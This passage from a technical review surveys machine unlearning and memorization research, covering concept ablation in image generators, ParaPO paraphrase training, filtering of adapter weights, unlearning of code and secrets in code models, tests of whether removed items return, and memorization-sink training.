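The effect on image quality is less clear. Kumari and colleagues measured it mainly for artistic styles and characters, where changing only part of the network was enough. For memorized pictures, changing all of the image network's weights worked best, but this could degrade other images more.

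The method also changes the model's output only for the prompts it trains on and similar ones. After the team removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) describes a similar failure in the version for memorized images, where a vague sentence about volatile cryptocurrency prices still produced the bitcoin that the method was supposed to remove.

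### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Concept ablation needs a list of items to remove. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, instead train a language model to avoid word-for-word copying in general. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents, compared its next 32 tokens with the originals, and kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely. A larger model then paraphrased each passage. For a passage x and its paraphrase y, training minimises

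−log σ(β[log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − log(p(x)/p₀(x))])

Here p is a text's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the paraphrase relative to the memorized wording.

The effect extended to passages outside the training pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had closely reproduced 15.6% of a set of book passages, and ParaPO reduced this to 1.6%. For web passages, the rate fell from 33.4% to 21.6%. Two standard unlearning methods aimed at the books cut the book rate to almost zero but left the web rate at about 28%. ParaPO was much less effective when the team used random passages for training, leaving the book rate at 12.6%. ParaPO evidently depends on the model responding differently to text it has memorized.

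The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 58.0% to 53.5%. Its success rate at quoting famous books and poems on request fell from 26.5% to 1.5%.

To preserve the ability to quote, Chen and colleagues trained another model, Tülu 3 8B, with a label indicating whether copying was allowed. They reversed the preference when copying was allowed and mixed in ordinary preference data. After training, the model closely reproduced 7.6% of web passages when copying was forbidden and 16.1% when it was allowed, compared with 19.9% before training. With copying allowed, it could quote almost as well as before (27.5% against 28.0%). Changing the label brings the quotations back, so the text must still be in the model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

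### Filtering an adapter's weights

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, need neither the training data nor a list of items, but their method works only on adapters. People share hundreds of thousands of these online, usually to add a character or style to an image generator. An adapter adds a matrix ΔW to each weight matrix that it changes, and standard algebra splits that matrix into separate channels:

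ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel responds to one pattern of input, vᵢ, and adds one pattern to the output, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The team hypothesized that generally useful channels mostly reuse the main patterns in the base model's weights, whereas channels that hold a particular picture do not. The filter therefore measures the share of uᵢ and of vᵢ (by squared length) that lies within those main patterns, and multiplies the two shares to score the channel. Shares of 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.4, and the milder version of the filter then keeps 40% of the channel. The stricter version deletes any channel that scores below the level expected of random patterns.

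The main tests used adapters trained on data in which 50 pictures appeared 50 times each. For an adapter trained on celebrity faces for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average SSCD similarity to the repeated pictures fell from 0.93 to 0.52 with the milder filter and 0.44 with the stricter one. On the larger model SDXL, it fell less, from 0.84 to 0.68 and 0.67 respectively. The milder filter improved the scores for visual quality and caption match in all six main tests, but average similarity stayed above 0.5 in every one, so many outputs probably still counted as copies.

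Another experiment gives better evidence that the filter separates memorized pictures from useful patterns. When the team kept only the high-scoring channels, similarity to the repeated pictures fell to about the level of the base model without the adapter. When it kept only the low-scoring channels, similarity stayed high and image quality fell. The team measured similarity with CLIP, which is less specific to copying than SSCD.

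The filter can also remove the content an adapter was made to produce. Yu and colleagues tried it on 20 adapters from the sharing site Civitai, and ten volunteers judged that it suppressed copyrighted characters better than four other methods. In one example, an adapter for toy-like pictures of the cartoon hero Goku produced a visibly different character after filtering. Many training pictures share Goku's appearance, so the filter removes more than the details of single pictures.

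### Unlearning in code models

In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) took four unlearning methods developed for ordinary text and tested them on CodeLlama-7B. They first trained the model on 100 program files for ten passes to make sure it had memorized them, then tried to remove them. The methods reached about 90% on the team's forgetting score, but the model lost more than 60% of its ability to solve programming problems. Some of the models refused to write code, and others repeated line breaks or produced programs with broken syntax.

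Their own method, PROD, gives the model something sensible to write instead. At each position in an unwanted file, it sets the probability of the correct token to zero and keeps the most likely alternatives in their original proportions. It then trains the model to match the new probabilities. PROD preserved much more coding ability than the other methods, though longer passages were still harder to remove without damage.

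Shan and colleagues later compared PROD with 14 other methods, including their own, and with the model trained without the items. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last two columns show results on stricter versions of two standard sets of programming problems.

| Model | BLEU similarity to the removed code | Examples with 50 copied tokens (of 300) | HumanEval+ solved (of 164) | MBPP+ solved (of 378) |
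|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the items | 0.485 | 201 | 78 | 225 |
| Trained without them | 0.091 | 11 | 71 | 227 |
| PROD | 0.230 | 63 | 64 | 212 |
| FLAT | 0.076 | 9 | 43 | 200 |
| SimNPO-KL | 0.098 | 7 | 79 | 220 |
| UNBIND | 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 219 |

SimNPO-KL lowers the probability of the unwanted code while limiting changes to the model's predictions on other code. Its results came close to those of the model trained without the items, but it was less reliable elsewhere, reducing the number of MBPP+ problems CodeLlama-7B solved from 125 to 77. Another method, GradDiff, left Qwen unable to solve any problem in either set. Shan and colleagues developed UNBIND themselves, and more tuning might have improved the other methods.

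UNBIND has the best scores but leaves the weights unchanged. As the model generates output, software checks its internal activity at one layer for signs of the unwanted code. If the signs are strong enough, the software shifts the activity in a direction that makes that code less likely. Anyone who holds the weights can switch this off. The model's output also matches the unwanted code far less closely than the output of the model trained without that code (0.004 against 0.091), so UNBIND does not make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the code.

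Both teams removed code that they had just trained the model on, which may be easier than removing something from its original training. Chu and colleagues instead targeted email addresses, internet addresses and access keys that code models had memorized in ordinary training. Their method, CodeEraser, raises the model's loss on these secrets, lowers it on the surrounding code, and keeps predictions on other code close to the original. They removed the secrets in 32 files at a time. The share of tokens in the secrets that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B predicted correctly fell from 96.3% to 8.5%, while its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval went from 61.1% to 61.7%. Raising the loss on whole files, rather than only on the secrets, cut that success rate to 40.7%.

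Chu and colleagues count a secret as forgotten when the model predicts it no better than it predicts unseen code on average. This test is too lenient because ordinary code is more predictable than a random key. One of the smaller models passed this test while still correctly predicting 45% of the tokens in the secrets.

The method also doesn't scale well. CodeParrot's coding ability held up when the team removed up to 128 samples at once, but declined noticeably at 256 and 512. By the team's measure, a smaller version of CodeParrot had memorized secrets in about 377,000 training files.

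*Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (Gu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning greatly reduced leaks of personal details in eight code models. For CodeLlama-34B, the share of answers that revealed such details fell from 32.7% to 5.0%, with little loss of coding ability. But the people were fictional, and the baseline was the original model, which had not been trained on their details, so the "leaks" may have come from information in the prompts rather than from memory.

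By these figures, about 3% of all answers after unlearning revealed details nobody asked for, down from 15%. The team also warns that unlearning makes models more likely to reveal such details, but only their share of the remaining leaks rose, from 47% to 66%.

### Whether a removed item can return

The five minutes of training that stopped nearly all copies may have broken only the link from the caption to the picture. Pruning seems to have done this in Stable Diffusion, where other inputs still retrieved most of the pictures. The speed of the training therefore doesn't show that a picture occupies a small, separate part of the network.

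*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) applies a similar test to models from which developers had erased concepts. It works backwards from an erased picture to find starting noise from which the model produces that picture again. The search found noise that could plausibly have occurred by chance and that regenerated the pictures accurately, and the paper concludes that the models had not forgotten them. But the search needs the picture itself, so the result is convincing only to the extent that erased pictures are easier to recover than comparable pictures that were not in the training data.

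Further training could be a more practical test of removal. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights can train a removed concept back in, but if the new data contain the concept, this is weak evidence that the model had retained it. An item's return after training on unrelated data would be stronger evidence, because that data could not have supplied it. Even then, a model that never saw the item would have to remain unable to produce it after the same training.

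Another possible test is to compress the model. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and rounding could undo unlearning that changed the weights only slightly. An item that reappears after rounding must have remained in the weights, but one that doesn't may have been removed or only hidden more thoroughly. The main experiments on concept ablation, ParaPO and code models tried other prompts but ran neither of these tests.

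Preventing regurgitation in ordinary use may be enough for some purposes. A company that keeps its weights private and wants its chatbot to stop copying novels into users' stories has little reason to care whether someone could still recover the novels by searching inside the network. ParaPO suits this purpose better than removing books one at a time, because it also reduces copying of passages that nobody has listed. It is less suitable when someone has asked for their personal data to be deleted, or when anyone can download the model.

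### Damage to similar items

Unlearning often damages what the model was meant to keep. Kumari and colleagues found that removing Van Gogh's style sometimes made images in Monet's style slightly worse. Shan and colleagues measured damage to code by the increase in the model's loss. After FLAT, a method that trains the model towards a stock reply, loss rose by 24% on ordinary code the model was meant to keep, 30% on code that did similar things to the removed examples, and 31% on code that shared only their format. Similar function therefore doesn't explain all of the extra damage.

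We would expect such damage if specific items share weights with general patterns, but a crude method could damage a model no matter how it stores specific items. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, raising the loss on whole files did serious harm, while a more selective version did almost none.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, provide better evidence by using the same removal methods on two kinds of text. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. In one dataset, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the repeated material included strings of random tokens. They then searched for the neurons most responsible for the memorized text and switched them off. With the better of their two search methods, this removed the random strings effectively with little harm to the model. Removing the repeated stories was harder and did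 more damage to the model's predictions on new stories.

The researchers conclude that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same components it uses for language in general. They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, ordinary training does not find a solution that separates the two. Another possible explanation for the experiment's result is that the neurons behind a random string are easier to find because nothing else in the data resembles it.

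The adapter results seem to suggest the opposite, since Yu and colleagues could partly separate memorized pictures from useful changes. An adapter is added to a finished model that can already generate images, which may make the two less likely to mix. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues also tried to make removal easier by changing the original training. In their first attempt, repeated passages updated only one group of neurons, and all other text updated only the rest. The resulting model was worse at predicting new text, and switching off the first group made it worse still, because the other neurons had adapted to its presence.

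Their second design, memorization sinks, works better. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are active for every passage. The remaining 30% form a pool, and each passage activates its own fixed selection of them every time it appears. The shared neurons train on everything, so other text keeps overwriting what they learn about any one passage. A neuron in the pool trains on fewer passages and retains more about each. After training, the developers switch off the whole pool.

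On the small story dataset, switching off the pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two-thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorized them. Predictions on new stories were about as good as after ordinary training. In larger tests, with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the pool closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Removal was therefore cleaner than with methods applied after ordinary training, but some trace of the repeated stories remained in the shared neurons. The researchers have not yet tested whether a determined user could still extract the stories.

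The design also requires developers to recognise repeated items before training and give every copy the same label, so that all copies activate the same neurons. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions were mislabelled, but isolated the memorised text much less well at 50%. For code, the labelling software would have to recognise an edited copy of a function as the same item, which current deduplication tools often fail to do.
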